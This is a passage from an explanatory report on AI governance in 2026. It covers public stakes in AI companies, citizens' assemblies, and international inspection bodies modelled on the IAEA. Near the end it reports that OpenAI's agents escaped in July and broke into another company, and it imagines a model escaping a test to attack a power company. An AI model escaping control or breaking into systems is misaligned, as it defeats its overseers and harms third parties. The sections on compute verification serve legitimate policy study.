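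Amodei mentions a different route, "universal capital accounts", in one sentence of his June essay. These are investment accounts in people's own names, so citizens would own assets directly and the government would have no shares to vote. Anthropic published more detail at the same time in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work*. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* explains that the accounts are the company's main proposal for a future in which unemployment stays near 5%, and that children, young adults and workers in exposed jobs could draw on them. Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as a supporter of AI wealth funds, but the framework lists such funds as only one of several options the company is studying for much higher unemployment.

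Outside the United States, governments are more likely to get shares in return for help. Kalash describes reports that India might take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer that has had government support, though this was still only a possibility in July 2026. Britain opened a £500 million fund in April to invest directly in British AI companies. A government that buys shares has a stronger claim to them than one that takes them without paying, but it can lose its money.

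| Proposal | What the public would own | Who would vote the shares | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of every large AI company | A federal commission | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A mixture of AI companies and other assets | Not specified | Company proposal |
| Altman's reported idea | 5% of each leading AI company | Not specified | No deal; Trump "might" take stakes |
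| Universal capital accounts | An investment account for each person | Not specified | Company proposal |
| Indian stake in Sarvam AI | A small share of one company | Not specified | Reported as possible in July 2026 |

### How much would a share of Anthropic pay?

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. Suppose a public fund held half of it, paid out 4% of the holding each year and divided the money equally among 340 million Americans:

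- Half of $1.75 trillion is $875 billion.
- 4% of that is $35 billion a year.
- Each person would get about $103.

With a 5% stake, each person would get about $10. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives OpenAI's value in November, and a 5% stake in OpenAI would add about $7. At Sanders's payout rate of 5%, half of Anthropic would pay $129 a person. His estimate of more than $1,000 depends on a fund eight times as large that includes chip makers and data centres as well as AI developers.

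These sums assume that the fund costs nothing to run and that investors value Anthropic as highly after the levy as before it. They also assume that the fund can get the cash, which is harder. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends. Lichtenberg reports that in May Anthropic was on course for $47 billion in annual revenue, and $35 billion is about three-quarters of that. If Anthropic paid no dividend, the fund would have to sell 4% of its shares every year, and after ten years it would own 33% of the company instead of 50%.

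How much each person received by then would depend on the share price. The table assumes that the fund sells 4% of its remaining shares each year, that Anthropic issues no new shares and that the population stays the same.

| Change in Anthropic's value over ten years | Payment per person after ten years, from half the company | From 5% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $34 | $3 |
| Stays the same | $68 | $7 |
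| Grows 10% a year | $178 | $18 |
| Grows 20% a year | $424 | $42 |

Sanders's bill does not settle whether the fund should use its shares to raise cash or keep them for their votes. Under its terms, no payment may "require the sale" of the shares. Without sales or large dividends, the cheques would be small or would have to be funded from elsewhere in the budget. If the commission chose to sell, it would soon lose its power to block anything. The companies could pay dividends instead, but a company still borrowing or raising money to build data centres has little cash to spare.

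His office also says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. That is right in the sense that the public would have paid nothing for its shares, but families who had come to rely on the payments would still receive less.

### Is Alaska a good precedent?

Supporters of a public fund usually mention Alaska, which has saved part of its oil income in its Permanent Fund since the 1970s and pays a yearly dividend to residents. According to Sanders's bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

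Alaska can pay this much because it has few people. Its fund holds over $89 billion, according to the published summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That is roughly $120,000 for each of about 740,000 residents. A half stake in Anthropic would be worth less than $2,600 per American, and even Sanders's $7 trillion would be only about $21,000 each.

DeHaven points out that Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil and gas that their governments already owned or controlled, whereas the shares of an AI company belong to somebody else. Sanders's argument about training data may justify some payment, but it doesn't determine how much, and it applies poorly to a company that makes robots or cooling equipment.

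Alaska also spread its risk by investing its oil money in bonds, property and shares in thousands of companies, so its fund can do well when oil does badly. Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies and could not easily sell them. OpenAI's plan is closer to Alaska's in this respect, and safer for people who would depend on the money.

### Can the government own a company and regulate it?

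A government that owns shares in an AI company gains when their price rises. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that this would give it a reason to help the companies grow. Suppose a regulator wanted to withdraw a dangerous Anthropic model, and doing so would cut the company's value by a fifth. A public fund with a 5% stake would lose $17.5 billion, while one with a 50% stake would lose $175 billion, and officials would have to explain to voters why their cheques from the fund were smaller.

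Taxes create a milder version of this conflict. The federal government takes 21% of corporate profits, so it already has some interest in the success of the companies it regulates. But it taxes every company, including the rivals of the one under investigation, whereas a stake ties its interest to particular firms.

*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes three ways public ownership could go wrong. A regulator might treat a company leniently to protect its share price, and a department buying software might favour a company the government partly owned. A president might also pressure a company for political ends and claim to be protecting the public's investment. The government's attempt to exclude Anthropic from defence work in 2026 makes this last risk easy to imagine. Huddleston and DeHaven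 also worry that a government shareholder could influence what chatbots may say or gain access to users' conversations. Sanders's bill has no clause stopping the commission's directors from voting on either matter.

Like Thierer, they doubt that officials can pick the winners, and they recall confident headlines about MySpace and Yahoo. This is a good argument against negotiating a stake in one or two favourites, but a weaker one against a levy on every company above a threshold or a fund that invests broadly.

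*The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, goes further and argues that a government that shares in profits will inevitably start to direct the business. "Inevitably" is too strong, since Alaska's fund owns small stakes in many companies and does not run them. The warning fits the federal deals better, because officials arranged them one company at a time and the same government gives these firms contracts, permits and export licences.

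Kalash shares many of these concerns but thinks rules could contain them. He would put any public stake in a ring-fenced fund, separate from every ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a purely financial task. A company partly owned by the public would still be subject to competition law, product liability and safety rules, and would not be entitled to contracts or a rescue. He says companies might accept such a deal because giving up a few per cent of their shares could cost them less than harsh regulation or a break-up.

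That is the best available design for sharing money. It would stop a minister from using the public's votes as a threat. It would work better still if Congress set one percentage for all companies, because then no company could offer shares in return for favours. But the public would still benefit from a high share price, and it would give up the say in company decisions that Sanders wanted.

### Would investors leave, and would a tax work better?

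The Center Square quotes analysts who expect Sanders's levy to drive AI companies abroad. The bill covers the simplest case, in which a company moves its legal home overseas. It would still treat that company as American if the same shareholders owned most of it, or if its management and much of its business remained in the United States. The rule would be less effective against engineers who started a new company in London or Toronto.

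The levy on later share issues may be the bigger deterrent. If a company worth $100 billion, half of it already owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from a new investor, it is then worth $110 billion. The fund automatically owns half, or $55 billion, and the investor expects shares worth the $10 billion it paid. That leaves $45 billion for the other private owners, who had $50 billion before. They lose $5 billion each time the company raises $10 billion, unless the new money earns enough to offset the loss. Backers of a start-up would also know that they would lose half of it once its AI receipts passed $200 million. A single gift of 5% would do much less damage, provided investors believed the government would not seek more later.

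There is also a legal risk. Huddleston and DeHaven cite their colleague Ilya Somin, who argues that taking half of a company's stock without paying for it would violate the Fifth Amendment even if Congress called it a tax. Courts usually give Congress wide room to tax, but a levy that also takes half the votes looks more like a seizure than most taxes do. If the government had to pay the market price, half of Anthropic would cost $875 billion and the public would gain nothing at the start.

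Ordinary taxes avoid most of these problems. Amodei suggests taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax, which investors pay when they sell assets at a profit, to fund income support if many people permanently lose their jobs. Anthropic's longer list, quoted in Gizmodo's *What happens if AI causes 25% unemployment*, also includes broad consumption taxes and levies on AI use, measured by computing or revenue. At its May revenue rate, a 7.5% levy on Anthropic's revenue would have raised about $3.5 billion a year, as much as a 4% payout from a 5% stake. The Treasury would receive cash without selling assets or holding a board seat.

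The advantage of owning shares is that the public gains when the companies rise in value, even if they make no profit. Lichtenberg cites internal projections that OpenAI would lose $14 billion in 2026, so a tax on its profits would collect nothing while its owners grew very rich on paper. A capital gains tax also captures this wealth, but only when owners sell, and many never do. If AI does come to produce most of the economy's income, a public that already owned shares in the companies would not have to win a fight over taxes after they had become far more powerful. That is a good reason to start a small, broad fund now, while still relying on taxes for most of the money.

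It also matters whether the government pays for its shares. Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies losing this much money "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism would be fair if the government bought new shares and the companies used the cash to cover losses, but it doesn't apply to shares that companies give away. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, although Congress could still rescue one with other money.

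### What could give citizens a say without shares?

Even under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners would vote on behalf of ordinary people. There are more direct ways to ask the public what AI should do, and they don't require the public to own shares.

In 2023 Anthropic let members of the public draft rules for a model. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to recruit about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, incomes and regions. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates, left out statements that lacked broad support, and turned the rest into a constitution like the one Anthropic had written for Claude.

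About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on balanced, objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test for stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, which included age, race and disability.

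So the public can write workable rules, at least for a small model, without making it less useful. But Anthropic didn't have to adopt them. It kept its own constitution for its products and in 2024 added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic also chose the question, the first statements and the method of turning votes into rules. Participants voted alone, without hearing from experts or having to answer anyone who disagreed.

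A citizens' assembly is meant to supply that discussion. Organisers choose people by lottery, adjust the group to resemble the population, and bring them together for several days to question experts and agree on recommendations. Belgium did this for AI in early 2024, with 60 people over three weekends. The government had no duty to follow their advice, and European negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act the previous December. Meta ran a larger, also non-binding exercise with Stanford University in 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave.

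Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* lists newer attempts in which campaign groups and academics help write the rules. They are helping to draft a code of ethics for AI in the Dominican Republic and a bill in Colombia. The Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups, maintains that public participation doesn't hinder innovation, but these projects are too new to show whether that's true. They also mostly involve organisations, which may not want the same things as a random group of citizens.

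Ireland shows how an assembly can lead to a binding decision. In 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended that the country allow abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum the following year, and about two-thirds of voters agreed. The assembly had no power of its own, but politicians had committed in advance to considering its report.

A legislature could do something similar for AI without a referendum. It could require developers above a certain size to submit their models' rules to an assembly every year, and to publish a reason for each of the assembly's recommendations they rejected. A regulator could make some of the recommendations compulsory. An assembly would suit questions about values, such as how a model should treat a user's politics or when it should refuse an instruction, but not an urgent decision about whether to release a model, which may depend on secret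 test results and have to be made within days.

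## Could an international body hold any of the levers?

National regulators, public shareholders and citizens' assemblies can bind companies only in their own country. A government that slows its own developers can't be sure that others will do the same, and most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Several international AI bodies now exist, but none of them can inspect a data centre, block a model or make a company wait.

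The proposals for stronger bodies differ mainly in how much power governments would hand over.

| Power | What the body would do | What governments would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Report on what AI can do and how it could cause harm | Almost nothing |
| Set standards | Agree on common tests and safety thresholds | Pressure to follow them |
| Inspect | Check whether companies and countries follow the rules | Foreigners in their data centres |
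| Grant or deny access | Reserve chips or models for those who follow the rules | Limits on whom their companies may supply |
| Slow development | Tell leading developers to wait | Outside limits on their strongest companies |
| Build jointly | Train frontier models in a shared project | Shared control of the most valuable systems |

### What has OpenAI asked for?

OpenAI has asked for several of these powers at different times. In May 2026 it supported a US-led body that would include China, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026). On 8 June, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist called in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) for an international organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

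Altman's article in the Financial Times on 1 July emphasised access instead. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his proposed forum of government representatives, technical experts and others. The forum would agree on standards, publish impartial analysis of what models can do, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

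Access is a real incentive for a country with no frontier developer. Losing it would be a weak penalty for OpenAI or Google, which make the models themselves, so the forum would need some other leverage over them, such as control over their supply of chips. A country that lost access could also download an open-weight model a few months behind the best models. OpenAI would gain customers from the arrangement. It hasn't explained who would decide whether a member had broken the rules.

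Members would also depend on the US government. The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 cut off citizens of allied countries too, and the Commerce Department lifted it only the day before Altman's article appeared. Unless the United States gave up the power to do this again, a country could follow all of the forum's rules and still suddenly lose access.

OpenAI returned to the idea of a slowdown in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for compatible international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Two weeks later Altman spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he asked for common tests, rapid incident reports and a way for countries to verify compliance.

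None of these statements explains who could order a slowdown, how long it would last or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Time is also short, because Altman and Pachocki expect that AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and few treaty organisations have gone from proposal to working inspections in under two years.

### Would a coalition of democracies work better?

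Amodei would start with a coalition of countries that already trust one another. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, share AI's economic benefits and defend one another with AI. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. To join, a country would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt protections for its citizens. The coalition would later admit countries that are less obvious allies as they met these standards.

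A small group of like-minded governments could agree on rules faster than the whole UN. Amodei's coalition would also reward outsiders for changing their behaviour. But it would slow China only by withholding equipment, and the Chinese government would have little reason to admit inspectors from a group whose purpose was to stay ahead of it. The coalition also suits Anthropic, whose main foreign competitors are Chinese.

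A rival might accept inspections in exchange for chips, but only if the United States were willing to sell them. Amodei's plan allows for this in principle, since he hopes the whole world will eventually join. In practice, Chinese officials would have to believe that changing China's policy would end the restrictions, but American leaders talk about staying ahead of China whatever it does.

### Belfield's four institutions

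Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, would use chips to hold a whole system together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions, each of which could begin on a small scale:

1. **National regulation.** Developers tell their own government about large training runs, protect the weights, report how they use big data centres and submit models to independent tests.
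2. **An International AI Agency.** It brings the national systems into line with one another, checks that they work, and helps countries share research and benefits.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Countries that fail the agency's checks can't import the most advanced chips. A registry gives every chip an identity, and auditors later check at random that chips are where their owners claim.
4. **An allied partnership.** The United States and its allies train frontier models together with companies, in a few heavily guarded places. Other projects join later, and the partners eventually seek agreements with their adversaries.

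In Belfield's design, the agency could inspect, the chip agreement could deny access to chips, and the partnership could build AI, as a "CERN for AI" would. This design is more complete than Altman's or Amodei's because it backs inspections with a penalty. It still depends on the few countries that make advanced chips or the equipment used to make them, because any one of them could keep supplying a violator. The partnership would also carry many of the risks of a national AI project.

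Belfield expects the system to take years or decades to build. He assumes better models will keep needing more computing power. He admits the plan would be less persuasive if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

### How does the International Atomic Energy Agency work?

Altman and Belfield both borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Most of its inspections rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They work like this:

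1. A country declares its nuclear material and the design of its nuclear facilities.
2. The operators record every delivery, shipment and loss.
3. Inspectors compare these records with what they count, weigh and sample. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
4. If the agency's 35-country board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports this to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

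The amount unaccounted for is the opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments and the closing stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 109.8 kg, the missing 0.2 kg may be a measurement error. A gap near 8 kg would worry them far more, because the agency treats that amount as roughly enough for a bomb.

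Inspectors can't find undeclared nuclear material by checking a country's accounts of what it has declared. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger, optional agreement that allows inspectors to visit more places and take environmental samples.

Detection doesn't guarantee a remedy, either. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

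### Where does the nuclear comparison fail?

| Feature | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Chips and data centres |
| How much is dangerous | A fixed amount, about 8 kg of plutonium | An amount of computing that falls as methods improve |
| What a theft leaves behind | A shortage | Nothing missing, because the thief copies the weights |
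| How inspectors recognise forbidden use | Samples reveal how far someone has enriched uranium | The same chips can train a model or answer customers |
| What inspectors might learn | Mainly quantities and some plant designs | Possibly the weights and training methods |
| Who must accept inspection | Mainly countries without the bomb | The countries with the leading developers |

The comparison is strongest for chips. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item on the main nuclear export control list, while only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. That should make production easy to track, but chips still disappear after sale. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024.

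Better algorithms make those missing chips more important. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100s running for 100 days, if each did 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a developer could get the same result after three years with about 1,100 chips. Inspectors could hardly overlook a data centre with 29,000 chips, but 1,100 would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

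A chip registry cannot recover copied model weights, but it might limit what a thief does with them, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, and so does training its successor. Regulating chips is therefore more useful for controlling the scale of AI than for preventing anyone from obtaining a particular ability.

The IAEA is also a poor model for deciding which countries to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they offer. An AI agency modelled too closely on it would inspect countries that don't train frontier models and leave out the two that matter most, the United States and China. Both also hold vetoes in the UN Security Council, so neither would have much to fear from a referral.

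Arms control between the superpowers is a more useful precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Each government accepted the other's inspectors because it wanted the same access to the other's factory. The treaty needed only two signatures and no referral to the UN.

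### What can anyone verify today?

Chatham House argues that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. American companies would object for the same reason. An AI agreement therefore has to let inspectors check compliance without seeing confidential information.

Belfield describes one way to do this. An auditor sends coded problems to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is busy with an undeclared training run can't answer in time. The auditor learns only whether the chip was in use. But the method works only if the auditor knows about the chip and nobody has tampered with it.

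*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review by Baker, Kulp and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identified six largely independent approaches. These include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and human methods such as whistleblower programmes. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once, but engineers had yet to build or properly test much of the equipment.

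How well inspectors could do their job now depends on the promise:

- **Reporting serious incidents.** This needs no inspection at first. A country could hide an incident, but victims, journalists or intelligence agencies might expose it.
- **Declaring large data centres.** The biggest sites are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips inside if the owner let them in.
- **Testing models before release.** Visiting testers could examine a model on the developer's own computers. They would struggle to prove that the developer later released the same version.
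- **Pausing training while existing models stay in service.** Nobody can yet check this reliably without seeing a good deal of what the chips are doing.

A slowdown needs the last promise. A cruder agreement could require whole data centres to be switched off, which inspectors could confirm from their power supply, but millions of customers would lose a service they use every day. Governments might accept that in an emergency, but they would be unlikely to accept it just to gain six months for more tests.

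### What exists in December 2026?

The UN created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It produces a yearly report that may not prescribe policy. The United States was one of two countries to vote against the experts' appointment in February 2026. The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every UN member, which first met in July. Magliveras, a professor of international law, points out that neither body can produce binding rules and that no UN treaty on AI is under discussion (2026).

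In the same month, China launched a rival effort, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It is a treaty organisation based in Shanghai. China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight more that joined soon afterwards. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Chinese state news agency report (Cao and Sun, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

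WAICO is meant to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, encourage open-source development and align technical standards. It deals only with civilian AI. Its council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided two-thirds of members attend. With 38 full members, 26 would have to attend and 18 could carry a vote. Members' annual contributions will follow the Universal Postal Union's graded system, and the council may also accept money from companies and other governments.

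The powers Magliveras describes would not let WAICO inspect a laboratory or stop a release. He raises the possibility that it could adopt binding principles later, but even then a member could leave with a year's notice.

The United States has built a supply-chain coalition called Pax Silica. It began in December 2025 with a handful of countries and had 21 members by June 2026, including the EU, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Its founder, the American official Jacob Helberg, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) noted that the alliance so far rested on declarations of principle.

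On 15 November ten of the participants signed another declaration, on protecting technology and infrastructure. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) proposes five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience.

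| Body | Members | What it can do | Money | Binding duty on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish evidence | UN support; nothing for inspections | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Hold discussions | UN support; nothing for inspections | None |
| WAICO | 38 founding countries | Train people, match buyers with suppliers, align standards | Graded contributions and approved gifts | None so far |
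| Pax Silica | 21 in June 2026 | Coordinate supply chains and security | No known common budget | None |
| US-China talks | Two | Discuss warnings and tests | None of their own | None |

The IAEA has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. Lawfare warns that plans for new AI organisations often neglect funding, even though donors strongly influence what an organisation does. An AI agency that relied on donations from Washington, Beijing or the AI companies could hardly inspect them with confidence.

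Like Amodei's coalition, Pax Silica focuses on chips, but it has none of his tests for democracy or repression, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are members. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chip-making equipment, are also members, so Pax Silica could one day enforce something like Belfield's chip agreement. So far, its members have agreed to protect the supply chain from outsiders, but not to make supplies depend on safe behaviour.

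### What did the United States and China agree?

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents. After that month's summit, the United States also announced a regular dialogue on AI, Axios reported. In mid-November the channel still wasn't working, and officials were relying mainly on direct contact between senior people, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. Before the leaders met again, Bessent said the two sides would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

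Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while in China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

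A promise that appears only in one side's spoken account is hard to enforce, since each government can later describe it as it likes. The 2024 precedent was firmer because the White House put in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump also told the same summit that Washington opposed any global regulation of AI, according to the Indonesian report *APEC Gagal Dukung Sistem Perdagangan Berbasis Aturan WTO untuk Tahun Kedua* (2026). In September he had rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins", Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported. He may accept a private arrangement with Xi, but he is very unlikely to lead the forum Altman has in mind.

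An incident channel would still be worth having. If an American model escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have only hours to decide whether the attack was deliberate. A call from Washington might prevent retaliation. The call would help much more if both sides had already agreed what counts as an incident, who must call, and what technical evidence they would share.

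### What about countries with no frontier companies?

Most governments will never regulate a frontier developer at home, but their citizens will use the models, compete with them for work and suffer from their misuse. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

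Access to AI may matter more to many poorer countries than a seat on an international body. Chatham House finds that these countries often prioritise infrastructure, data and computing over rules of their own. China has understood this. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports an offer of 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. SESEC's list of WAICO members in August included 13 African countries, while The National's list for Pax Silica included none.

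Jiji Press' *China Seeks to Expand Economic Influence through APEC Using AI* describes a Chinese effort to draw developing countries into China's economic bloc, and SESEC asks whether those countries will end up adopting Chinese standards. China invited the United States to join WAICO in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Even if the United States joined, neither organisation as it stands would give a country like Kenya any influence over when OpenAI or Moonshot releases a model.

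Smaller countries can bargain, because both sides want their minerals, electricity, data centre sites and customers. Kazakhstan appears on both lists, and others could follow its example instead of choosing a side. They would do even better by jointly asking for terms such as guaranteed notice before a supplier cuts off a model.

The nuclear treaty is a model for such a bargain. It promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb, and the IAEA still supports cancer treatment and farming research in poorer countries. The agency's board reserves elected seats for every region. An AI agency could similarly combine inspections with computing time for local universities and hospitals, and give countries without AI companies enough votes to prevent the United States and China from setting all the terms. Altman told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco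 alone" could not make the most important decisions, and a forum led from Washington would only partly address that concern.

### Does lasting cooperation have to wait for a crisis?

Chatham House thinks a durable international system may emerge, but only when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the difficulty of coordinating. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it gains little by letting others do it. The UN can't overrule powerful members, and its search for consensus weakens whatever it produces. Governments also depend on AI companies for much of their information about their models.

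Events in 2026 mostly support this view. OpenAI's agents escaped in July and broke into another company, and within three months the Security Council had met and two rival powers were discussing an incident channel. But the incident did little damage, and only small commitments followed.

But waiting for a crisis is dangerous. The first serious one might be a pandemic that nobody can reverse, or it might lead each government to blame the other and speed up its own programme. A frightened government can decide within a day to admit inspectors, but training them and inventing their instruments takes longer.

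The response to the Chernobyl disaster shows how preparation can speed up international agreement. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for two days. By September, countries had adopted a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They could move that fast because the IAEA already existed, had experts from both sides of the Cold War and had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

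The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) recommends building cooperation this way, one domain at a time, without first seeking agreement on broad principles. The easiest preparations would be a common definition of an AI incident, joint exercises for the emergency channel, and trials of monitoring equipment on a few ordinary data centres. None requires Trump or Xi to accept a global regulator, and the trials could show engineers whether a verified slowdown is possible before anyone needs one.
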